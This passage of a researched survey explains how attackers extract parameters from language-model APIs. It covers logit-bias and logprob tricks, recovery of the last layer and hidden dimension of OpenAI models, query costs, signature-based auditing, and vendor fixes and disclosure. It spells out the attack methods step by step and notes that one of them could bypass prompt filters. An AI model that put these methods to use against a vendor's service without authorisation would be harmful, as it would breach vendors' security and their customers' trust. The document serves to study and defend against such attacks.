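They had more success with a trick that covers several prompts with one query. They put a very large bias on one token, so that the model produced it repeatedly, and a slightly smaller bias on four others, so that these filled the remaining places in the top five. Each repetition makes the text one token longer and so counts as a new prompt. If the model repeats the token 50 times, a single query measures four tokens on 50 prompts.

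Finlayson and colleagues found that the API returned different results for the same query. They suspected that OpenAI was running copies of the model on different hardware, with slightly different outputs, and sending each query to a random copy. Mixing logprobs from several copies would ruin the calculation, so they left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the gap between their logprobs to identify which copy had produced the result. This left only three slots for the tokens being tested. With four copies in use, their estimate rose from 25,000 to 133,000 calls per prompt, and the estimated total cost rose from $512 to $2,724.

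After collecting the first *d* logit vectors, the attacker can recover each further full output with far fewer API calls, measuring only *d* entries because the known relations between logits determine the rest. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate about 800 calls per further output. They point out that one person could do the expensive first stage and share the result with everyone else.

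### Recovering logits from less information

Carlini and colleagues also asked how much a vendor would have to remove to stop them. Suppose the API returns only the top token's logprob, and the only permitted bias is −1. An attacker can't push an unlikely token to the top this way, but lowering its score makes every other token slightly more likely. In the Paris example, a bias of −1 on "the" raises the logprob of Paris from −0.170 to −0.143. The probability *p* of "the" follows from that change:

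p = (exp(y_before − y_after) − 1) / (1/e − 1) = (exp(−0.027) − 1) / (−0.632) ≈ 4.2%

This matches the true value. The method is less accurate than the others because a token with a probability of one in a million changes the top logprob by less than a millionth.

If the API returns no logprobs, the attacker can still measure the gap between two tokens' scores with logit bias alone. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, so the attacker can raise the bias on "the" until it replaces "Paris". If a bias of 2.9 still gives "Paris" and a bias of 3.1 gives "the", the gap is about 3. Each further query can halve the interval between those two biases, so the attacker can narrow the gap down as precisely as they like.

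Testing many tokens at once takes fewer queries than testing them one at a time. If the attacker biases 300 tokens and the model outputs token *k*, then *k*'s biased score is at least as high as each of the others, so a single reply provides about 300 inequalities. A program combines the inequalities from many replies to narrow the possible range of every logit. Replies are most informative when each token has a similar chance of being output, so the best version of the attack chooses biases that make those chances similar.

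| What the API returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Four tokens against a reference | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top five logprobs | Five tokens, no reference | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Top logprob | Bias of −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Token only | Halving, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Token only | Many tokens at once | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Token only | Many tokens, evenly matched | 3.7 | 18.0 |

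Each extra bit of precision halves the error. By these figures, the attack needs about 15 times as many queries when the logprobs are hidden. Attackers can't improve much on 3.7 queries per logit, because a reply that names one of 300 tokens carries at most about eight bits of information. Using a simplified model of how logits vary, Carlini and colleagues calculate that no attack could save much more than one query per logit.

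Finlayson and colleagues give a higher estimate of the cost without logprobs, $16,384 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. They assume a search that simply halves an interval with each query, but the figure looks too low even for that method. It is based on eight queries per token, whereas halving an interval from a width of 100 to one millionth takes about 27. That would raise the cost to around $55,000, so nearly all of the savings come from testing many tokens at once.

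None of these methods can determine the overall level of the logits, which affects neither the probabilities nor which token is chosen. Chen and Gong overcame this limit in 2026 by exploiting rounding. Computers store large numbers less finely than small ones. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers are about 0.000002 apart just below 32 and about 0.000004 apart just above it. Chen and Gong use logit biases to push two tokens' scores across such a boundary, then observe which token is chosen. The result depends on how the computer rounded each score, and therefore on the original scores. Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic and the range of the logits, at most 52 queries give the exact logits of two tokens. Using replies that contained only tokens, Chen and Gong recovered the entire last layer of a small pretrained model, a matrix of 512 × 64 weights, up to an unknown *G*.

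Without logit bias, the attack is far harder, but it is still possible if the API returns the logprob of each token the model picks. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the hidden dimension under that restriction. They used prompts made of odd mixtures of characters, including emoji and Braille, because a model that has never seen such text spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They repeated each prompt up to a million times, until they had a large set of tokens that had all appeared in response to every prompt in a group. This gave them a complete table of logprobs from which to make the estimate.

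Ellis and colleagues' estimates of width for 32 open models were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right and 12 were within 10%, but some were off by half or more. The attack used a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as Carlini's attack using the top logprob and a bias of −1. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. Ellis and colleagues also used response times to estimate the number of layers and total parameters, with average errors of about 50% for models with more than 3 billion parameters.

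### The results on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models available on 1 January 2024. They used the method that measures four tokens against a reference.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of dimension | Cost of layer | Error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not extracted |
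| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not extracted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. Nobody had confirmed the dimensions of ada, babbage and babbage-002 before. The researchers agreed to OpenAI's request not to publish the dimensions of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models.

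Carlini and colleagues are inconsistent about how many layers they extracted. In the text, they write that both attacks worked on all five models. But according to the notes to their results table, they chose not to run the layer attack on babbage-002 or the gpt-3.5-turbo models to protect the weights. The costs listed for these models are estimates. The table gives errors only for ada and babbage, and the abstract claims only those two layers. The evidence therefore supports two recovered layers and five recovered dimensions.

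The errors for ada and babbage are similar to those for the GPT-2 models, and about 30 to 40 times smaller than those for random weights. As with the open models, the researchers used the true weights to find the best *G* before calculating the errors. An attacker without OpenAI's cooperation would have the matrix *W* · *G* but could not compare it with the true weights.

Recovering the last layer took fewer than 20 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for babbage. The bills were small because these models were very cheap to query. Recovering the dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 cost four times as much as for the instruct version, although both took fewer than 40 million queries. Part of the reason may be that gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven tokens to each query, while the attack itself needs only two.

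Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to continue to the next layer down. The layers below the last one include nonlinear steps. In their summary of the work, the researchers explain that even one such step breaks the argument, because the outputs are no longer sums and multiples of one another.

### A second reading of gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues had no agreement with OpenAI about what they could publish. They first tested their method on open Pythia models with hidden dimensions between 512 and 1,024, and each time the singular values dropped exactly at the model's hidden dimension. Between 1 and 19 February 2024, they then collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, version 0125. For this model, the drop came between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values.

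They think this is too high and guess that the true hidden dimension is 4,096. Errors in the data can only raise the count. In the four-token model at the start of this section, if the attacker misreads the last logit for prompt C as 0 instead of −1, the resulting vector (3, 4, 7, 0) is not a combination of the logits for A and B. The attacker then counts three directions and concludes that the hidden dimension is 3. In the same way, 504 corrupted outputs could make a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 look like one with 4,600. The errors could have come from the researchers' code or from OpenAI's service.

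The researchers chose 4,096 because designers traditionally set the hidden dimension to a power of two. This is a weak basis for an exact figure, since two of the LLaMA models have hidden dimensions of 5,120 and 6,656, and babbage-002 has 1,536. The measured range also includes 4,608, which is nine times 512 and would be an ordinary choice. Choosing 4,096 also means assuming that 504 outputs, more than 8% of the sample, were bad, which is a lot to assume without having found any. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650, and the same researchers use it that way in later work.

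Carlini and colleagues' result can't settle the question, because their number remains unpublished and the two teams tested different versions of the model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo has around 7 billion active parameters, as other models of width 4,096 do. This estimate depends on their guess that the width is 4,096. They add that the total could be much higher if the model is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

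### Model images as an auditing tool

Finlayson and colleagues use the term "image" for the set of all outputs that a model's last layer can produce. For the four-token model, the image is every list of logits in which the third equals the first plus the second, and the fourth equals the first minus the second. Someone who knows this can check, without knowing the prompt, whether an output could have come from that model. The logits (5, 2, 7, 3) could have, but (5, 2, 7, 4) could not, because the fourth logit would have to be 3.

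With a real model, the auditor finds the combination of known outputs that comes closest to the output in question and measures the remaining difference. Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70m, whose developers published many snapshots saved during training. An output from the snapshot at step 120,000 fitted that snapshot's image, but not the images of the snapshots immediately before and after it, or of any similar model they tested.

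This gives customers a way to check what a vendor is serving them. By sending the same prompts at different times and comparing both the logits and the image, they can tell several kinds of change apart:

| Logits for the same prompt | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | New hidden prompt, or retraining that left the last layer alone |
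| Changed | Changed in a few directions | LoRA update, a cheap form of retraining |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full retraining |

The third row is still partly theoretical because the researchers left efficient detection of LoRA updates to future work. They also suggest using images to catch a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of a non-commercial licence. A match would be strong evidence, but failing to find one would prove little, because slightly retraining the last layer changes the image.

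On these grounds they argue that the leak's benefits outweigh its harms and that vendors should regard it as a feature. Customers can check for unannounced changes, and vendors can prove which model they are running. A competitor who learns the hidden dimension can't use it to improve its own model. Cheaper access to full outputs helps people copy a model's behaviour or reconstruct a hidden prompt, but they could already do both.

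Carlini and colleagues treat the same leak as a security vulnerability. They, too, see no immediate practical consequences from exposing the last layer, and worry more that later attacks might recover more of a model. The two groups therefore disagree more about whether vendors should fix the leak than about its present harm. The auditing argument has a practical weakness because it relies on vendors continuing to offer the options that make recovery possible, and OpenAI and Google have both restricted them.

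Anyone who has recovered a model's image can also fake the model's output by adjusting invented logits to satisfy the same relations. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, proposed a stricter test. The normalisation step before the last layer gives every hidden vector the same length, so the vectors lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and genuine outputs must lie on the ellipsoid's surface as well as inside the image. In the paper's comparison of four open models, each model's outputs lay closer to its own ellipsoid than to any other by several orders of magnitude.

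Forging such an output appears to require knowing the ellipsoid, which is much harder to recover than the image. The number of outputs needed to recover the ellipsoid grows with the square of the hidden dimension, and the computing time grows with its sixth power. The queries alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo (assuming a hidden dimension of 4,650), and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The researchers extrapolate that the calculation for the 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years with their present method.

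They suggest that a vendor could give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a customer sued over a harmful answer and the vendor denied having produced it, the third party could check the logprobs against the ellipsoid. The customer would need to have saved complete sets of logprobs, though, and many of the newest commercial models don't return any.

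## Exact recovery, equivalent recovery and imitation

The matrix that Carlini and colleagues calculated for ada differs from the one OpenAI stores, but it would produce exactly the same answers if the earlier layers were suitably adjusted. "Stealing the weights" can therefore mean anything from obtaining the vendor's own numbers to producing a separate model that is good at the same job.

### Four possible results

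| Result | What the extractor has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers | The vendor's parameters, apart from rounding | Two-label logistic regressions, 2016 |
| Equivalent parameters | Different numbers that give identical outputs, because they differ from the originals only by a symmetry | Small ReLU networks, 2020 |
| Fidelity | A model that agrees with the original on nearly all inputs | Small neural networks copied in 2016 |
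| Accuracy | A model that does as well as the original on some task | Ordinary distillation |

Carlini and colleagues take the terms "fidelity" and "accuracy" from earlier work by Jagielski and colleagues. Accuracy is how often a copy gives the correct answer, while fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. If a classifier labels 90% of images correctly, a copy that also scores 90% has matched its accuracy, but if the two models make their mistakes on different images, they disagree on 20% of all images.

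Anyone who has all of a model's weights, or equivalent ones, has a copy that agrees with the original on every input. But a copy can agree with the original on almost every input and still have quite different weights.

The ranking is less useful when someone recovers only part of a model. The 2024 attack recovered equivalent parameters for one layer and nothing for the rest, so the attacker can't run the result as a language model. Distillation produces a complete working model. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) uses the term "exact extraction" for recovering parameters and applies it to the 2024 attack, although the attack did not find the stored values.

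### Symmetries of the last layer

The four-token model from the previous section shows why. Suppose someone doubles the first column of its output projection matrix *W* and adjusts the earlier layers so that the first hidden number is half as large. Prompt A's hidden vector changes from (2, 1) to (1, 1):

| Original row of W | Logit | Row after doubling | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
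| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | (2, −1) | 1 |

The logits are the same for this prompt and for every other. Tripling the column would work too, and so would mixing the two columns, as long as the hidden vector changes to match. For any *d* × *d* matrix *G* that has an inverse:

(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h) = W · h

An attacker who sees only the right-hand side can't tell *W* from *W* · *G*.

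The argument requires that the earlier layers can produce *G*⁻¹ · *h*. If the body of the model ends by multiplying by a weight matrix, changing that matrix is enough. A transformer is more complicated because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Carlini and colleagues prove that adjusting every layer's input and output weights also produces *G*⁻¹ · *h*, so nobody can extract *W* exactly from the logits.

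With normalisation, fewer changes go undetected, because the hidden vectors have a fixed length that an arbitrary *G* would not preserve. Once the attacker takes this into account, *G* has to be orthogonal, meaning that it performs a rotation or reflection, which preserves length. For ada, an arbitrary *G* contains 1,048,576 unknown numbers, and an orthogonal one has about half as many degrees of freedom.

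The unknown *G* hides some information about the tokens. In the table, the third row is the sum of the first two before and after the doubling, so the attacker can rely on that relation. The last two rows are at right angles in the original but not after the doubling. Researchers often use such angles to measure how similarly a model treats two tokens, but the attacker can't read them from *W* · *G*. Recovery up to an orthogonal matrix would reveal them, since rotations and reflections leave angles unchanged.

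The ambiguity arises because the attacker doesn't know the hidden vectors. Carlini and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues on models that add a private last layer to public layers. The attacker can run the public layers to calculate the hidden vectors, then solve for the last layer without an unknown *G*. A company that adds its own last layer to an open model therefore has less protection than one that keeps the whole model private.

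Some uses of a model's hidden vectors don't require knowing *G*, because multiplying the vectors by it destroys no information. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's logprobs. They converted the logprobs into hidden vectors, each multiplied by the same unknown *G*, and trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from them. It recovered 60% of coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

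### Narrowing down G

An attacker can use the normalisation step to reduce *G* to an orthogonal matrix. Suppose the toy model's hidden vectors (a, b) all have length 1, so they lie on the circle a² + b² = 1. If the attacker's version of *W* has its first column doubled, the matching hidden vectors are (a/2, b), which lie on an ellipse half as wide as it is tall. The attacker can undo the doubling by stretching the ellipse back into a circle and halving the first column to match. A rotation would turn the circle into itself, so the attacker could not detect it.

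In two dimensions, an ellipse with an unknown centre has five unknown coefficients, and each output gives one equation. In *d* dimensions there are d(d + 3)/2 coefficients. For babbage-002, whose hidden dimension is 1,536, solving for them takes about 1.2 million outputs, each with logprobs for at least 1,536 tokens. In their 2025 paper on these ellipsoids, Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at about $1,000, nearly 90 times Carlini and colleagues' estimate for recovering the layer up to an arbitrary *G*.

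Fitting the ellipsoid is harder than making the queries. It is so slow that Finlayson and colleagues timed it only for hidden dimensions from 8 to 256. They recovered the ellipsoid of a model with a million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. Carlini and colleagues had tested the idea on Pythia-14M, also a very small model.

The normalisation formula includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Both groups had to allow for this constant because it leaves the outputs slightly inside the ellipsoid. On some small models, Carlini and colleagues' procedure returned a surface that was not an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues switched to a procedure that can only return ellipsoids, but it slightly underestimated how far the last layer stretches the sphere.

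Noise in the logits also makes recovery less accurate. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, although the hidden dimension could still be read. Nobody appears to have recovered a production model's last layer up to an orthogonal matrix.

Quantised weights might in principle remove the ambiguity. A weight stored in 4 or 8 bits can take only 16 or 256 values. Multiplying *W* by the wrong matrix would almost certainly produce other values, so an attacker could look for the *G*⁻¹ that makes every entry of *W* · *G* a permitted value. Carlini and colleagues write that only one matrix would fit, although swapping two columns would also keep every entry permitted. Such a swap only renumbers the hidden dimensions.

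They left the search to future work. It belongs to a class of NP-hard problems, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, though particular cases can be easy. Some encryption systems are based on similar problems. The attacker would also have to know or guess the permitted values.

A symmetry that holds in exact arithmetic can fail on a real computer because of rounding. Chen and Gong used rounding to find the overall level of the logits, but their method did not remove *G*.

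### How much of a model the last layer holds

The original GPT-3 models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so ada's last layer would hold 50,257 × 1,024 numbers, or about 51 million.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Numbers in last layer | Total parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 51 million | 350 million (assumed) | 15% |
| babbage | 2,048 | 103 million | 1.3 billion (assumed) | 8% |
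| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 131 million | 7 billion | 1.9% |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 262 million | 65 billion | 0.4% |
| Largest GPT-3 | 12,288 | 618 million | 175 billion | 0.35% |

The totals for ada and babbage assume that these models are the versions of GPT-3 with the same hidden dimensions in OpenAI's 2020 paper. If so, the attack recovered a substantial part of ada. But ada was a very small model even then, and the share shrinks as models grow. Doubling the hidden dimension doubles the size of the last layer but roughly quadruples the size of each layer below it, and larger models usually have more layers. Carlini and colleagues did not attack the largest GPT-3, but the attack would have left more than 99.6% of its parameters secret.

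The unknown *G* also accounts for a larger share of the last layer in wider models. It is about 2% of the numbers in ada's last layer, but would be 24% in the largest GPT-3, which has the same vocabulary and twelve times the hidden dimension.

### Why the method stops at the last layer

Once attackers have *W* · *G*, they can undo the last layer by turning any set of logprobs back into a hidden vector, scrambled by *G*. This lets them observe what the rest of the model computes, but they may not be able to treat the next layer down in the same way.

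The method depends on the last layer being linear, meaning that the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their outputs. Suppose instead that a layer takes a single number *s* and returns (s, ReLU(s)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An input of 1 gives (1, 1), and an input of −1 gives (−1, 0). If the layer were linear, these outputs would add up to (0, 0), the output for an input of 0, but they add up to (0, 1). They also point in different directions, so an attacker who counts directions would conclude that the layer received two numbers when it received only one, and would then calculate the weights of a linear layer that doesn't exist.

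Khilar observed the same effect on a larger scale. In a toy model, eight numbers passed through a layer with 32 nonlinear neurons, and the outputs spread over 40 directions. The attack returned 40 dimensions, with no sign that anything was wrong. Khilar then looked at small groups of neighbouring outputs, because a curved surface is nearly flat over a small area, and found only seven or eight dimensions. This method can reveal that a layer has a bottleneck, but not the layer's weights.

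Layer sizes also matter. The last layer expands a few thousand numbers into as many as 100,000, so its outputs occupy only a small part of the available space. Inside the body of a transformer, each layer returns a vector as long as the one it receives. Its outputs can fill the whole space, so there may be no such restriction to measure.

Khilar goes further and argues that the outputs don't contain the information at all. In the same toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in the nonlinear layer's input weights had no effect on any output, so no method could recover them from the outputs. The weights that had no effect were those acting on the 56 of 64 possible directions that the toy model's inputs never used. Real models probably leave far fewer directions unused, since even GPT-2 Small's final hidden vectors used 757 of 768. Khilar leaves open whether the result extends to realistic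 architectures.

Nonlinear steps between layers don't always prevent recovery, since attacks on ReLU networks have recovered several layers separated by them. Those attacks relied on kinks in the ReLU function and on freely chosen numerical inputs, which language-model APIs do not accept. The obstacle for language models therefore seems to be the lack of a known method, and nobody has proved that one can't exist.

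Work on the layers below has so far studied components in isolation. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) covers the feed-forward block, one of the two main components of a transformer layer. In its experiments, the attacker knows the block's dimensions, sends chosen vectors straight into it and reads its direct output. An API customer can't send vectors straight into the block or read its direct output, because earlier layers determine its input and later layers transform its output. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) covers attention, the other main component, in a simplified setting that its authors say has no immediate implications.

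### Learning the whole distribution without the weights

Another line of work tries to capture everything a language model would write without trying to recover its parameters. It starts from a pattern that Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found in open models and reported in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*.

A model's logits can be arranged in a table with a row for each opening text. Each column pairs a possible continuation with a candidate for the token after it, and each entry is the logit the model gives that token after the opening and the continuation. If the continuations are all empty, this is the table of logits from the 2024 attack, and the last layer limits it to *d* independent rows. With longer continuations, the last layer no longer imposes that limit, but Golowich and colleagues found that they could still approximate every row fairly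 well by combining a small number of patterns. They call this property low logit rank.

The tests used tables with up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations. The quality of the approximation stayed about the same as the tables grew, which suggests that the pattern would continue in tables too large to build. The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared early.

If one opening's row is a combination of the rows for other openings, the model's answers to those openings are enough to work out how it would continue the first. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate text for a target prompt while sending OLMo-1B, an open model, only unrelated nonsense. The results matched OLMo-1B's predictions more closely than several alternatives did, including versions of the model saved earlier in training. They point out that this method could get around a filter that blocks certain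 prompts.

Six weeks later, in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same researchers published an algorithm that learns the entire model. It sends text to the model, reads the logits for every possible next token, and builds a much simpler machine from them. The machine's state is a list of numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has a matrix that updates the state when that token appears, and another matrix turns the state into logits for the next token. Golowich and colleagues prove that if the original model is close enough to having low logit rank, the algorithm needs a manageable number of queries and the machine's probabilities for whole texts will be close to the original's.

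Real models don't satisfy that last condition to the degree the theorem requires. The error has to fall as a high power of the number of patterns used, but in OLMo2-1B it fell as roughly the 0.1 power, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many patterns. The demonstration was also limited to a simplified version of the algorithm, which learned from TinyStories-8M, a very small model of children's stories. It produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

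Even if it worked perfectly, this method would achieve fidelity and not parameter recovery, because the machine has a different architecture from a transformer and its matrices are not the original's weights. But the method uses the same kind of query as the 2024 attack and much the same linear algebra, so the vendor might not be able to tell from its logs whether a customer was recovering parameters or imitating behaviour.

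Imitation and recovery overlap when the imitation is perfect. The 2024 attack uses only logprobs, so if a copy reproduced all the original's logprobs exactly, anyone could run the attack on the copy and obtain the original's last layer up to *G*. The copy would therefore contain an equivalent of that layer, whatever its own architecture.

Actual imitations are far less precise than that, which can be shown by checking whether their outputs lie on the original's ellipsoid. The outputs of a model with equivalent parameters do, while a separately trained model has its own ellipsoid. In Finlayson and colleagues' tests, this distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 even from the last version saved before it. A distilled model would normally differ from its teacher far more than those two versions differ from each other.

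### The limit in late 2026

The last layers of ada and babbage appear to be the most that any published attack has recovered from a production language model. *From Models to Services*, published in November 2026, still uses that attack as its example of exact extraction from such a model. More recent research has mainly reduced the information an attacker needs, usually with less precise results.

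Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, showed that an attacker can approximate a model's last layer without probabilities if the API reveals how the model ranks all its tokens. They replaced each logit with the token's position in the ranking and otherwise followed the 2024 method. On a version of Pythia-70M, the singular values still dropped at the hidden dimension, and the calculation gave an approximation of the last layer up to *G*. The approximation was too coarse to reproduce the model's own rankings. More samples improved it, but so slowly that getting close to the exact layer might take exponentially many.

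If an API lets customers ban tokens, they can work out rankings it doesn't list by banning the most likely token, asking again to get the second, and continuing through the vocabulary. One of the examples used 65,536 rankings of 50,304 tokens. Collecting these through bans would take about 3.3 billion queries, for a model with only 70 million parameters. The method fails if the API ranks only the top few hundred tokens. With the top 512, the recovered matrix was further from the original than the last layer of a sister model trained on slightly different data.

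Other methods estimate a model's size and shape without recovering any weights. Besides their own method, Ellis and colleagues describe one by Li (2026) that needs only text. Li asks a model obscure factual questions and infers the number of parameters from how many it answers correctly, because storing more facts takes more parameters. These methods give only approximate figures, whereas the 2024 attack found exact hidden dimensions.

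The 2024 attack depends on access that vendors have since cut back. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer accept the queries used in the attack.

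## How vendors responded

### BigML's reply in 2016

When a Wired reporter asked BigML about the extraction of its decision trees in 2016, the company said the research posed no threat to its platform. *Hype or Reality?*, a post by atakancetinsoy on BigML's blog, explained the company's reasons.

BigML's main argument was that its customers had no need to extract their own models, because they could download them and make predictions free of charge, whereas Amazon and Microsoft charged owners for predictions from their own models. The argument is fair about Amazon, where Tramèr and colleagues recovered one model with 1,485 queries. An owner who needed more predictions than that would have saved money by extracting the model.

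BigML also let owners sell predictions while keeping the model hidden, which gave buyers a reason to extract it. BigML replied that no customer was selling predictions at the time. That limited the harm in 2016, but a hidden model could still be extracted. Tramèr and colleagues had set up a decision tree this way and recovered every path in it from a second account.

BigML added that an owner could make extraction prohibitively expensive by raising the price per prediction. At the minimum price, 1,000 predictions cost between 10 cents and $5, depending on the buyer's subscription, so the 1,150 queries needed to extract that tree would have cost at most $5.75. At $1 per prediction, they would cost $1,150. But as Tramèr and colleagues point out, anyone who wants more than 1,150 predictions from this model gains by extracting it, and a higher price doesn't change that number. At $1 per prediction,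 a customer who needed 5,000 predictions could save $3,850 by extracting the tree instead of paying $5,000.

BigML had a stronger argument about complex models. The method for tracing paths through a single decision tree doesn't work on a random forest, which combines the answers of many trees. BigML said it would encourage sellers to use such models if it ever took paid predictions seriously, and that it could easily detect and slow down the systematic queries needed to copy one. But in 2016 it let owners sell only single decision trees, and it gave no evidence that it could detect those queries.

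BigML also called many of the results obvious, since anyone can label data with a model and train a copy on the labels. It said that someone who looks up enough air fares can reproduce an airline's pricing strategy without knowing how the airline sets its prices. This comparison describes imitation well but doesn't cover exact recovery, which BigML conceded was interesting academically. The company compared extraction to defeating copy protection and expected intellectual property law to discourage it, though it knew of no major lawsuit over a machine-learning model.

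### Disclosure in 2023 and 2024

Vendors responded differently to the language-model attack. Carlini and colleagues followed security researchers' practice for software flaws, telling the vendors first and publishing after a standard 90-day period.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The researchers think of the method |
| October 2023 | They realise that it would work on live APIs |
| November 2023 | They build a working demonstration |
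| December 2023 | They notify vendors |
| After the 90 days | Google changes its API |
| 3 March 2024 | OpenAI changes its API |
| 11 March 2024 | The researchers publish the paper |

Carlini and colleagues notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Delaying publication longer would probably not have kept the method secret. Finlayson and colleagues were collecting outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, before OpenAI's change, and during the disclosure period two other groups published similar ways of rebuilding logits. Carlini and colleagues argue that malicious users were also likely to find the flaw, even if no one reported it.

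The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models, and deleted all the data from the attack once OpenAI had checked their results. They withheld the hidden dimensions of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, which were still in use, but published those of the other three models because OpenAI had since deprecated them.

The team could get advance permission for only these five production models. The paper therefore contains no recovered numbers for Google's PaLM 2, although the researchers list it as vulnerable and nine of the fourteen worked at Google DeepMind. One of the others worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's consent also limits what the episode can show about the law, because no court has to decide whether a customer may do what the vendor has agreed to.

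### What OpenAI changed

According to Carlini and colleagues, both companies limited queries that combine logit bias with logprobs. The details of OpenAI's change are clearer, partly because it broke a customer's program. The customer worked out, in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Logit_bias does not work now*, that since 3 March logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned logprobs.

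The toy model from earlier sections, which completes "The capital of France is", shows the effect. Suppose its API returns the top two logprobs:

| Query | Most likely choice | Logprobs returned |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Paris | Paris −0.170, Lyon −2.170 |
| Bias of 6 on "the", before the change | the | the −0.055, Paris −3.055 |
| Bias of 6 on "the", after the change | the | Paris −0.170, Lyon −2.170 |

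The attack relied on the behavior in the second row, where the bias makes "the" appear in the logprobs next to "Paris". In the third row, the customer learns nothing about "the" from the logprobs, however large the bias.

A customer could try to get around this by using a bias to make the model produce "the" and then reading that token's true logprob, since an API that offers logprobs usually includes one for the token it has just produced. OpenAI seems to have blocked this method too. A user in another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, wrote that the company masks the logprob when the chosen token is outside the top 20.

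The change stops every version of the attack that reads a biased logprob, including the one that needs only the top logprob and a bias of −1. It doesn't stop methods that use only the model's chosen token. By Carlini and colleagues' figures, those methods cost roughly 10 to 15 times as much, which would raise their $2,000 estimate for the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to between $20,000 and $30,000. The real figure could be higher, because measuring many prompts with one query also depended on logprobs. A rival company could still afford that, but a hobbyist probably couldn't.

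Finlayson and colleagues doubt that a high price gives lasting protection, because one person can pay for the expensive first stage and publish the resulting outputs. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this cuts everyone else's work on each further output by a factor of about 24. The saving lasts only until the vendor retrains the last layer, because the published outputs no longer match the model after that.

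Customers could no longer look up the probability of any token they chose. The customer on the forum had been putting a bias of 100 on a few tokens so that the top logprobs would cover only those, which is a sensible way to restrict a model to fixed answers and measure its confidence in each. Auditors lost the cheap full outputs that Finlayson and colleagues wanted to use to detect unannounced model updates. Customers who used logit bias only to block words or steer the text were unaffected.

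OpenAI had made a similar tradeoff in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining two API options, "echo" and logprobs. Echo repeated the customer's prompt in the reply, and adding logprobs showed the probability of every token in that prompt. The combination would have let an attacker use one long prompt in place of many short ones. OpenAI kept each option available on its own.

Anthropic did not need to change its API. It had never offered logit bias, and Carlini and colleagues say that this alone protected it. They conclude that a small decision about an API's features can enable or prevent an attack.

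### Other defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to remove logit bias. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias, but thought that removing it could make an API much less useful. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a block-list, which would let customers ban tokens but not promote them.

If an API with a block-list computed logprobs after removing the banned tokens, a customer could ban the top five tokens, read the next five, and continue through the vocabulary. Limiting the list to 300 tokens, as OpenAI does for logit bias, would stop this long before the customer had the thousands of logits the attack requires. Even without logprobs, an unlimited block-list reveals how the model ranks its tokens. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues later used such rankings to approximate a model's last layer, though this took an enormous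 number of queries.

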